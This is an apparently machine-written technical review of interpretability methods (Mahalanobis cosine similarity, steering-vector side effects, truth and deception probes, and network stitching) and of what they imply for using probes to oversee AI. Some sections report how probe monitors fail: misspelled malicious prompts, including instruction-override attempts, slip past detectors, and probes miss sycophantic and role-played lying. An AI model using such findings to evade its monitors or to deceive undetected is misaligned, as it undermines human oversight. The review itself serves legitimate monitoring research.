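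Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study a measure that takes the data into account. For two weight vectors u and v, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the new inputs, which measures how much each activation varies and how pairs of activations vary together. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. MCS is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new inputs.

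The MCS weights directions by how much the new data vary along them, because a probe's weight in a direction affects its ranking of inputs only if the inputs differ in that direction. In the example, suppose the first activation has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with the third. If the third doesn't vary, the MCS of w and w′ is 1 and the two probes rank inputs identically. If the third has a variance of 0.01, the MCS is 0.89. If it varies as much as the first, the MCS is 0.2, the same as the ordinary cosine, and the probes rank inputs very differently.

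Ying and colleagues use MCS to explain how well a probe works on data unlike its training data. They train a reference probe on labeled examples of the new data and compute its MCS with the original probe. They relate this MCS to the original probe's signal-to-noise ratio s on the new data, which is the difference between the probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within a class.

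AUROC follows from s if the scores within each class have a normal distribution. For a random true statement and a random false one, the difference between their scores has a mean equal to the gap between the classes and a variance of twice the within-class variance. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With equally common classes, the MCS between the old probe and the best possible linear probe also depends on s. As the separation that the best probe achieves grows, the MCS approaches

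MCS = s/√(4 + s²)

For s = 2, the AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92 and the MCS is 2/√8 = 0.71. For s = −2, the values are 0.08 and −0.71, so the old probe still separates the classes but gives reversed answers. For s = 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the MCS is 0. Both measures change fastest near s = 0 and level off as |s| grows, so plotting AUROC against MCS gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 0.56 at s = 0.

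The prediction held up well on real activations. Ying and colleagues used 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, with three models and several layers of the largest one. For many pairs of datasets, they trained a probe on one and applied it to the other. A linear fit of AUROC against MCS had an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine. On the general language tasks, a version of MCS that accounted for the variance of each activation but ignored correlations between activations had an R² of only 0.002.

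The relationship weakens in four cases:

- **The wrong covariance.** Using the covariance within each class, rather than that of all the new data, lowered R² on the truth datasets from 0.98 to 0.83.
- **A different kind of reference probe.** Computing the reference by subtracting class averages, as Marks and Tegmark do, lowered it to 0.79.
- **Classes that are hard to separate.** In simulations where even the best probe separated the classes poorly, each task had its own slope, and R² across tasks was 0.67.
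- **Unequal classes.** In simulations where one class was much rarer than the other, R² fell to 0.84.

The best probe easily separated the classes in all the language-model datasets. Unequal class sizes could be a problem for an overseer looking for deceptive outputs, because such outputs may be rare.

A more basic limitation is that the reference probe requires labeled examples of the new data. Someone who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so the method is more useful for explaining a probe's performance than for predicting it. But estimating the covariance matrix requires no labels, so an overseer could compute the MCS between two candidate probes on unlabeled inputs. If the probes' scores are jointly normal and each probe's cut-off is its average score, the probes disagree on a fraction arccos(MCS)/π of the inputs, which is about 10% for an MCS of 0.95 and 25%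 for 0.71. From a low MCS, the overseer would learn that the choice of probe matters on these inputs, but not which probe is right.

### Do different steering vectors have the same effect?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* provides the main evidence that very different steering vectors can be interchangeable. It attributes this to the *null space* of the Jacobian J, which is the set of all vectors n with J·n = 0. Adding one of these vectors to a steering vector does not change the output, to a first approximation. The null space has d − rank(J) dimensions, where d is the number of activations, and even one dimension gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

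The researchers steered the middle layer of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, toward five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a vector v. They added random vectors perpendicular to v and used pretrained classifiers to score the trait in the outputs for 100 test prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

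They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was below 0.27 in all ten comparisons. The contrast was largest for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19.

These results suggest that a trait score isn't enough to identify a unique steering vector. There is less support for the claim that the vectors are equivalent because they differ only by a component in the null space.

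The experiments didn't establish how large the null space is. J has more rows (one for each of tens of thousands of vocabulary items) than columns (one for each activation, 4,096 in Llama), so its shape doesn't guarantee a null space. The paper infers one because the activations varied appreciably along only a small number of directions, 57 to 63 in the Llama layers it examined. But the estimate used only 200 prompts, so that number could not have exceeded 199.

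Random perpendicular vectors need not lie in the null space either, and the paper's measurements suggest that they don't. Adding a vector from the null space would barely change the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next token. In the paper's measurements, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits 54–105% as far as adding v did.

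The paper emphasizes a different comparison, in which the logits for v and v + n were closer together than the logits for v and a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two distances was between 0.47 and 0.73, but geometry accounts for much of this difference. If v and n have length 1, v + n is 1 away from v, while a random vector of length 1 is about √2 away because it is nearly perpendicular to v. A network that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. A change in logits doesn't always change the text, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any probability. Still, the measurements don't show the near-identical outputs that the null-space argument predicts.

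The null space can also change with the prompt, because J does. Two vectors are interchangeable across all prompts only if J maps their difference to zero for every prompt. When the researchers tested different kinds of prompts, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts similar to those used to extract the vectors. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for these traits. But d already divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance alone shouldn't raise it.

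Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose an explanation for such variation between inputs and report evidence consistent with it from experiments on 100 concepts. A steering vector usually deviates from the straight path between an input's current representation and one that expresses the target concept. This deviation can promote or suppress the target concept, depending on which other concepts the input involves. According to their analysis, one can estimate the size of the deviation's effect but can't tell from the same information whether it will help. Two vectors that point in almost the same direction can therefore have different effects on the same input.

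The sentiment result is hard to reconcile with the idea that directions perpendicular to v do nothing. A vector with a cosine of −0.54 to v has one component pointing against v and another perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular component had no effect, the vector should have pushed sentiment the opposite way from v. Either the perpendicular component offset the opposing one, or neither vector affected sentiment much.

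Cohen's d can't distinguish these possibilities, because it compares the two steered outputs with each other, not with unsteered output. Two vectors that barely change the output would also have a d near 0. The paper states that its vectors shift behavior as intended, but a stronger test would report how far each vector in a pair moved the trait from its unsteered level.

Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect on a trait even when no part of either vector is inert. Suppose a trait depends on the sum of two activations. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each raises the trait by 1. Their difference, (1, −1), has no effect on this trait but may well affect another.

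### Side effects of steering

A sentiment classifier can't detect a change in a model's political opinions or its willingness to contradict a source. Researchers also have to measure other behavior to find out whether two steering vectors are interchangeable in practice.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It compares five steering methods on 18 datasets. As in the non-identifiability study, one method averages activation differences and another uses a principal component. On Llama-3.1-8B, both of these methods improved accuracy by roughly 50% over the baseline in a test of *extrinsic hallucination*, which means making claims that neither the prompt nor the training data support. But the principal-component method reduced *intrinsic hallucination*, in which a model contradicts its prompt, while the averaging method made it worse.

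The two methods also intervened at different token positions, and the researchers selected the layer and strength separately for each, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of vector. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the possible explanations for differences between methods. Still, the result shows that two interventions can look equally successful on their target but have different effects elsewhere.

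The side effects a developer sees depend on the tests they run. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average in every case, so a developer who checked only those would have found little wrong. But steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B toward left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B toward right-leaning ones. By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's outputs too much on a set of ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

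Research on refusal also finds that different vectors can share some effects and not others. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), several distinct directions gave comparable control over refusals from safety training, but even five directions together couldn't reliably capture refusal in general contexts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Steering with them produced a shared trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much, but the style of refusal differed by direction. Removing directions from the activations, instead of adding them, revealed several separate components of refusal. Directions that look equivalent when added may therefore not be equivalent when removed.

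Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how common side effects are across 67 behaviors and three models. They steered toward one behavior at a time, at five strengths, and had a separate model score every output on all 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors they tested showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was between 0.20 and 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

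The small effect of random directions helps explain the results of the non-identifiability study. If most random directions barely affect behavior, adding one to a steering vector will rarely change a trait score. We can't infer from this whether two vectors extracted from data are interchangeable, because such vectors are far from random and tend to have much larger effects.

Ong and colleagues also found that the similarity between steering vectors poorly predicts their side effects. Ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative they tried explained 23%. This is partly because two vectors have the same cosine whichever one is used to steer, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviors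 significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. A low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

Steering with a feature that tracks only one concept can still change other concepts. Mueller and colleagues trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Using sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, they found that most features tracked only one of these concepts. But when they steered with the feature that best matched a concept, other concepts often changed too. They measured selectivity by dividing the effect on the target concept by the total effect on unrelated ones. The average was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and type of autoencoder, so the unrelated effects together were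 typically larger than the intended one. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the unintended changes.

It is possible to predict some side effects before steering. Ong and colleagues fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the layer where they add the steering vector, using only ordinary, unsteered outputs. They also trained a linear probe r_j on the later layer for each behavior j. The predicted effect of a steering vector v on that behavior is then proportional to

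(W·v)·r_j

For the top tenth of predicted side effects, this method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. Replacing W·v with the actual change in activations improved the predictions only modestly, so most of the remaining error came from the probes.

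## Do equally accurate probes agree on new inputs?

Equally accurate probes can disagree sharply on new inputs, and some give almost exactly the reverse of the right answers. Probes are strictly tied when they score about equally well on the same data. Many studies make a looser comparison. They take probes that are each accurate on their own dataset and test them on the other datasets. A failure shows that accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, but the probes weren't tied, because anyone with all the datasets could have ruled out the ones that failed.

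### Truth probes from different layers

Poulis and colleagues give an example of a strict tie. They fitted a separate truth probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes from layer 4 onward were almost perfect on 478 held-out statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored false statements above true ones (AUROC about 0), while probes from the middle layers ranked them correctly.

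Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler described one direction that tracks t regardless of wording and another that tracks t·q, which equals t for affirmative statements and −t for negated ones. A probe fitted only on affirmative statements can use either direction, because q is always +1 in its training data.

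For these statements, t·q is +1 exactly when the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both get +1, although only the first is true. A probe along this direction therefore detects whether the city and country match. At layer 7, this direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations, compared with about 10% for the general one. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that probes on early layers mostly capture surface features, before the model has computed whether the sentence is true.

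These probes read different representations, since each layer has its own activations. But an overseer still has to pick a layer, and the ordinary test gives no reason to prefer a middle layer to an early one.

The reversal may be less of a problem in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted four kinds of classifier on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. However, the AUROC only had to exceed 0.5 to count as success. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they used layers 12 and 13, around the depth where Poulis and colleagues found the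 two directions about equally strong, so probes on a later layer might have done better.

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, the four kinds of classifier in the same experiment had nearly the same AUROC on negated statements, which is some evidence that they agree. When a model separates true from false statements clearly, how the classifier is fitted may matter little. The classifiers could still disagree about individual statements despite their similar scores, as the ResNet copies did about individual inputs.

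Probes can depend on the prompt as much as on the layer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those fitted on the bare statements. At some layers, the original probes also became much less accurate on the new prompts. Probes fitted with differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another, so asking the model to judge a statement changed the probes more than rewording the question did.

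### Deception probes fitted on the same examples

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five deception probes. On held-out examples similar to the training data, three had an AUROC of 1.000, and the others had 0.996 and 0.948. On two unfamiliar test sets pooled together, the best probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over tokens, at 0.722. The probe that had scored lowest on the familiar examples came second, at 0.696. The probe that had scored 0.996, a logistic regression on the last token only, fell to 0.571.

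These pooled figures combine two very different results. Every probe except the last-token logistic regression scored above 0.95 on a test set called AI Liar, but none scored above 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios. The paper suggests that the gap comes from how the honest and deceptive examples differ. In both the training data and AI Liar, they contain the same answer and differ only in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In the role-playing set, the deception is in the answer itself. A probe could therefore do well on the training data and AI Liar by detecting an instruction to deceive.

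The choice of probe mattered a great deal on AI Liar, where one of the tied candidates did much worse than the rest, but less on the role-playing set, where even the best candidate did poorly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, scored 0.964 on the role-playing set with a logistic regression probe fitted on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The paper describes model size as a plausible explanation for the gap but includes no test of it.

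### Image probes that never saw the concept

Researchers also fit probes to image classifiers, where the weight vector is known as a *concept activation vector*. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of such a probe's accuracy depends on the concept itself. They used ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, including horses, cars and buildings. For each concept, they did the following:

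1. They trained a standard probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't.
2. They ran it on further images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it.
3. They trained a second probe with these mistakes as its positive examples, so that it never saw the object.
4. They tested both probes on the original task.

The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two weight vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in similar scenes, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. The standard probe for "car" appeared to respond to vegetation and stretches of road as well as to cars.

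A gap of seven percentage points is too wide to count as a tie, and anyone who compared the two accuracies would choose the standard probe. The experiment mainly shows that a probe can get most of its accuracy from an object's surroundings. But there were exact ties on the training data. Because there were only 100 training images and far more activations than that, a vast number of different weight vectors could separate the examples perfectly for each of the 148 concepts. Two common training algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, produce noticeably different ones.

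Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then replaced the background of each test image with a random one. The table shows the results for three of their methods. The segmentation probe learns from outlines of the object, and the mixed probe's weights are an average of the segmentation and standard probes' weights.

| Probe | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 55.1% |
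| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The standard and mixed probes were equally accurate on the original images, and both did little better than chance when the backgrounds changed. Choosing the better one would have raised accuracy by only two percentage points. The segmentation probe did best on the altered images, but it was too inaccurate on the originals to enter the candidate set. This resembles the structural failure of the skin lesion classifier, with the background in place of the surgeons' ink.

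### Searching for truth without labels

An early method ran into an even wider tie because it used no truth labels at all. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains the procedure. Researchers run a language model on many pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation, and record the activations. They then fit a linear probe that assigns a probability p⁺ to the statement and p⁻ to the negation. The loss for each pair is

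(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term penalizes that solution by adding 0.25 to the total. The total is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model besides knowledge would have this structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that other features can satisfy the objective equally well. Suppose we add one of two words, chosen at random, to both statements in each pair. A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever the first word appears, and the reverse whenever the second does. Its loss would be zero on every pair, even though which statement it labels true depends only on the added word.

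*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how the word can mislead a CCS probe even though it is the same in both halves of a pair. The word alone can't produce opposite verdicts, but it can induce a second feature that does differ within the pair. For example, let s be +1 for the statement and −1 for its negation, and let r be +1 or −1 depending on the word. If the network's activations also contain the product s·r, this product always has opposite signs in the two halves, and the word determines which half is positive. The loss favors whichever features of this kind stand out most in the activations, whether or not they are related to truth.

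Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency. Two methods that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of examples. In every case the researchers examined, the two methods agreed more often than independent errors would predict, which they took as a sign that the consistency condition does little.

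Like any method that relies only on opposite verdicts, CCS can't determine which verdict means "true". Burns and colleagues proposed checking this with conjunctions. "A and B" should be classified as true only when A and B both are, but if the verdicts are reversed, it will be classified as true whenever either one is. Most later truth probes learn from labeled statements, which avoids both this ambiguity and the random-word solution.

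### One notion of truth or several?

Researchers disagree about what it means when a truth probe fails on a new kind of question. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) conclude that language models probably have several representations of truth, one for each kind of task. They fitted probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, using seven question sets that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. The probes transferred well between similar sets of factual questions but lost substantial accuracy between most other pairs of sets.

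Most pairs of weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5. When Azizian and colleagues refitted the probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, accuracy stayed about the same, but probes for different tasks used almost entirely different activations, with less than 15% overlap for most pairs. Both results are weaker evidence than the failures of transfer, because of the limits of ordinary cosine similarity and because such a penalty may select different activations that carry the same information.

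They also tried to find a shared direction by training on six tasks and testing on the seventh. These probes did substantially worse than ones trained on the seventh task itself. Neither the best possible weighted combination of the six individual probes nor a nonlinear probe closed the gap.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that there is no general direction, since the fitting procedure may have returned a different one. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for each of five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and also worked well on the other four.

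The same probes failed on two kinds of lying:

- **Sycophantic lying.** The model first answers a science or mathematics question without any context. It then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and states a different answer. If it switches to the user's answer, the new answer counts as a lie.
- **Expectation-inverted lying.** The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement now goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie.

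The AUROC was around 0.55 on both. In the expectation-inverted case, a probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have scored 0, because the labels are reversed, and a probe that perfectly tracked the user's expectations would have scored 1. A score near 0.5 means the probes did neither reliably. People could also reasonably disagree about whether a true statement made in this role is a lie, which is a question about the target concept that no test of the probe can settle.

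Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. If they are right, the problem lies in how researchers select a probe.

However, joint training can succeed even if there is no shared feature. Suppose true and false statements in domain A have activations (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), while those in domain B have (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The weight vector (1, 1, 0) classifies both domains perfectly, but only by adding two unrelated detectors. If a third domain uses (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), the probe gives every statement a score of zero. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues report that a probe trained on all seven tasks at once did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate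 probes.

The two results are therefore compatible. Ying and colleagues show that one direction can work for every domain in its training data, while Azizian and colleagues show that training on several tasks doesn't produce a direction that works for a new one. An overseer who expects unfamiliar kinds of deception needs a direction that works beyond its training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

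The experiments also measured different things. Azizian and colleagues' probes predict mistakes in the model's own answers, and a model's arithmetic errors may have different causes from its factual errors. Ying and colleagues' five types consist of statements the model didn't write, most of them simple. The difficulty of the statements matters too. Poulis and colleagues fitted a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. So the activations contained information about whether the longer claims were true that the first probe didn't capture.

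There is better evidence for shared features among the five simple types, because probes transferred between them without any joint training. Ying and colleagues erased from the activations everything that a linear probe could use to recognize one type of truth, then fitted new probes for the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own types but transferred to only some of the remaining ones. This suggests that different types of truth share only some directions. In a further analysis, the largest share of the capacity went to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to a single general direction or to directions specific to one domain.

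Ying and colleagues also used a second procedure, which found several general directions instead of one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another and all highly accurate across the domains. After removing the general and partly shared directions, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and near chance elsewhere. So even if a model has a general representation of truth, many different probes can read it.

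The directions also had different effects when Ying and colleagues used them to steer Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how steering changed the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's probability. Domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93. The researchers suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions.

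How well a probe transfers can also depend on the model's training. Probes for the simple types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B, before it was trained to be a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore make an existing truth probe less useful for detecting sycophantic lying, which such training can encourage.

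### Refitting on the same kind of data

Probes are more stable when the training examples change but the kind of input stays the same. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) split a dataset into two halves of about 88,000 words each, with no sentences in common. They fitted part-of-speech probes on each half, at all 24 layers of the small language model Pythia-410M and at 19 points during its training.

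For each probe, they measured how strongly the model's next-token loss depended on the directions the probe used, then subtracted the same measure for a control probe, which learned an arbitrary label for each word. This gave a curve over training for each layer. The curves from the two halves had a median rank correlation of 0.93, and in 23 of the 24 layers their first clear peak came at the same training step.

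The subtraction accounts for some of this stability. When Wang and colleagues fitted probes on 1/64 to 1/4 of the data, the peak of the final measure was 0.98 to 1.14 times its original value with the subtraction and 1.7 to 3.1 times without it. They also compared properties of the directions, not the probes' answers to unfamiliar sentences. These results give reason to expect that random differences between training samples matter less than differences between datasets, at least for a concept as well defined as part of speech.

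### Probes as monitors

These disagreements matter in practice because developers have begun using probes to monitor AI systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from being a tool for studying networks to a way to detect misuse and deception. A probe reuses activations the model has already produced, so running one takes much less compute than having a second language model read every output.

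David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested probes that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to override a model's instructions. They trained five designs on 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. All five were over 99% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. When they left out one dataset at a time and tested on it, average accuracy fell to between 77% and 81%, and AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the design. The results varied widely with the dataset they left out.

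They then added typing errors to the prompts. In one test, they made about three small changes near the end of each prompt, such as hitting a neighboring key or replacing a question mark with a period. In a harsher test, they put a typo in every second word. They set each probe's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts and measured the change in the share of malicious prompts it caught:

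| Probe design | A few errors near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 points | −4.5 points |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | −0.3 points | −16.8 points |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | −0.5 points | −3.8 points |
| Highest-scoring tokens | −0.5 points | −3.9 points |

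The small neural network was the most robust design in the first test and the least robust in the second, so neither the original accuracy nor a single robustness test would have been enough to choose between the designs. AUROC alone would also have missed much of the problem. Errors near the end lowered the last-token probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts the probe caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

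A typo changes the activations sharply at the misspelled word, but the effect fades within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after each prompt and retrained the probe to read the activations at its end. This cut the loss from 12.0 points to 0.6. Accuracy on left-out datasets rose only from 77.5% to 81.5%, so most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets remained.

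A probe's verdict on the same input can vary with the deployed model's settings, including how many requests the hardware processes at once, because these settings affect numerical rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and tested each of them under others. The probes were stable overall, but two to nine times as many verdicts changed as the change in accuracy suggested. For instance, if 10 correct verdicts become wrong and 8 wrong ones become correct, 18 verdicts have changed, but the number of correct verdicts has fallen by only 2. Because Khatri compared each probe with itself, these figures give a baseline for disagreement that doesn't come from the choice of mapping.

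How activations are represented can also affect how well a probe transfers. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that represent each input by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors. On one model, standard probes had an AUROC of 63.0% and anchored probes had 75.3% when transferred from one set of mathematics problems to another. On safety-related data, the two types performed almost equally, at 78.3% and 77.9%.

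An overseer who is unsure how well a probe will work on new tasks could also set a stricter cut-off. Azizian and colleagues tried this with their probes for correct answers, aiming to approve at most 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With ordinary cut-offs, the probes approved 34% of wrong answers on average, and more than 60% on some tasks. The most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers approved from 52% to 24%.

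## Does a successful alignment between two networks show that they share concepts?

A successful alignment doesn't by itself show that two networks share concepts. Researchers can align networks that rely on entirely different evidence without losing accuracy, and a map can preserve every distance between representations while pairing the wrong concepts. What researchers can conclude from an alignment depends on what the fitting procedure compared and which inputs they used to test the map.

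### Two ways to fit a map

In stitching, the *sender* network supplies the first layers and the *receiver* network supplies the last layers. *Direct matching* fits the alignment map described earlier by choosing M and c to bring M·h_A(x) + c close to h_B(x), where A is the sender and B is the receiver.

A stricter version, the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem, allows only rotations and reflections. After subtracting each network's average activations, it finds

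M* = argmin_M Σᵢ ‖M·h_A(xᵢ) − h_B(xᵢ)‖², subject to MᵀM = I

The condition MᵀM = I prevents M from stretching or discarding any direction. To find the solution M*, we compute the matrix C = Σᵢ h_B(xᵢ)·h_A(xᵢ)ᵀ, factor it as U·S·Vᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and set M* = U·Vᵀ.

*Task-trained stitching* uses labels instead. Researchers freeze both networks, insert M and c between them, and adjust M and c until the combined network gives the correct labels. They usually call two networks compatible if the combination is at least as accurate as the receiver alone. The loss does not measure the difference between M·h_A(x) + c and h_B(x).

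The two methods can therefore produce very different maps. Suppose each network stores truth as a single activation of +1 or −1, and the receiver answers "true" when its activation is positive. Direct matching gives M = 1. In task training, every positive M produces the correct labels, but M = 100 has a lower loss than M = 1 because the usual loss falls as correct answers become more confident. The receiver then gets activations of ±100, which never occurred in its own training.

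### Stitching networks that rely on different evidence

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether task-trained stitching can distinguish networks that use different evidence. They made four datasets from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using ten background colors:

| Dataset | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | A digit on the color that always goes with it | The digit, which the color also reveals |
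| Digit | A digit on a random color | The digit |
| Color | A digit on a random color | The color |
| Color-only | A plain color | The color |

A separate ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, was trained on each dataset. Any of these networks can succeed on the Correlated images, whether it uses shape or color.

The first experiment followed standard practice and fitted the stitches on Correlated images. The receiver was the network trained on Digit, which had to ignore color. Every sender, including those trained on Color and Color-only, raised the receiver's accuracy above its baseline at all five positions tested. By the usual criterion, a network that reads colors was fully compatible with one that reads shapes.

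One possible explanation is that the color networks' activations still contained some information about shape, which the stitch passed on. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues fitted and tested stitches on Color-only images, which contain no digits. The receiver had learned from greyscale digits and was 99.0% accurate on them. With the Color-only sender attached, it was 100% accurate at every position.

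They then replaced the sender network's activations with 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one vector per class. These also stitched into the Digit receiver with full accuracy.

The last two experiments deliberately depart from standard practice by training the stitch on a different task from the receiver's. The first experiment doesn't have this limitation. Smith and colleagues also tested larger networks as supporting evidence. *Stylized ImageNet* is a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer indicates the class, so a network has to use shape.

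| Sender | Receiver | Best stitched accuracy | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong, ten species | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 100% | 76.1% |

These results are from the best of six positions, with one run each. Accuracy with the noise was below 5% at the first two positions and at least 96% at the other four.

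### Why an unrelated sender can work

A task-trained stitch only has to send each class to a region of activations that the receiver labels correctly. Suppose the sender's activations form ten tight clusters in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Unless the cluster centers happen to lie in an affine subspace of eight or fewer dimensions, a linear map plus a constant can send them to any ten targets. The stitch can therefore assign the ten clusters to the ten labels in any of 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and the training labels determine which.

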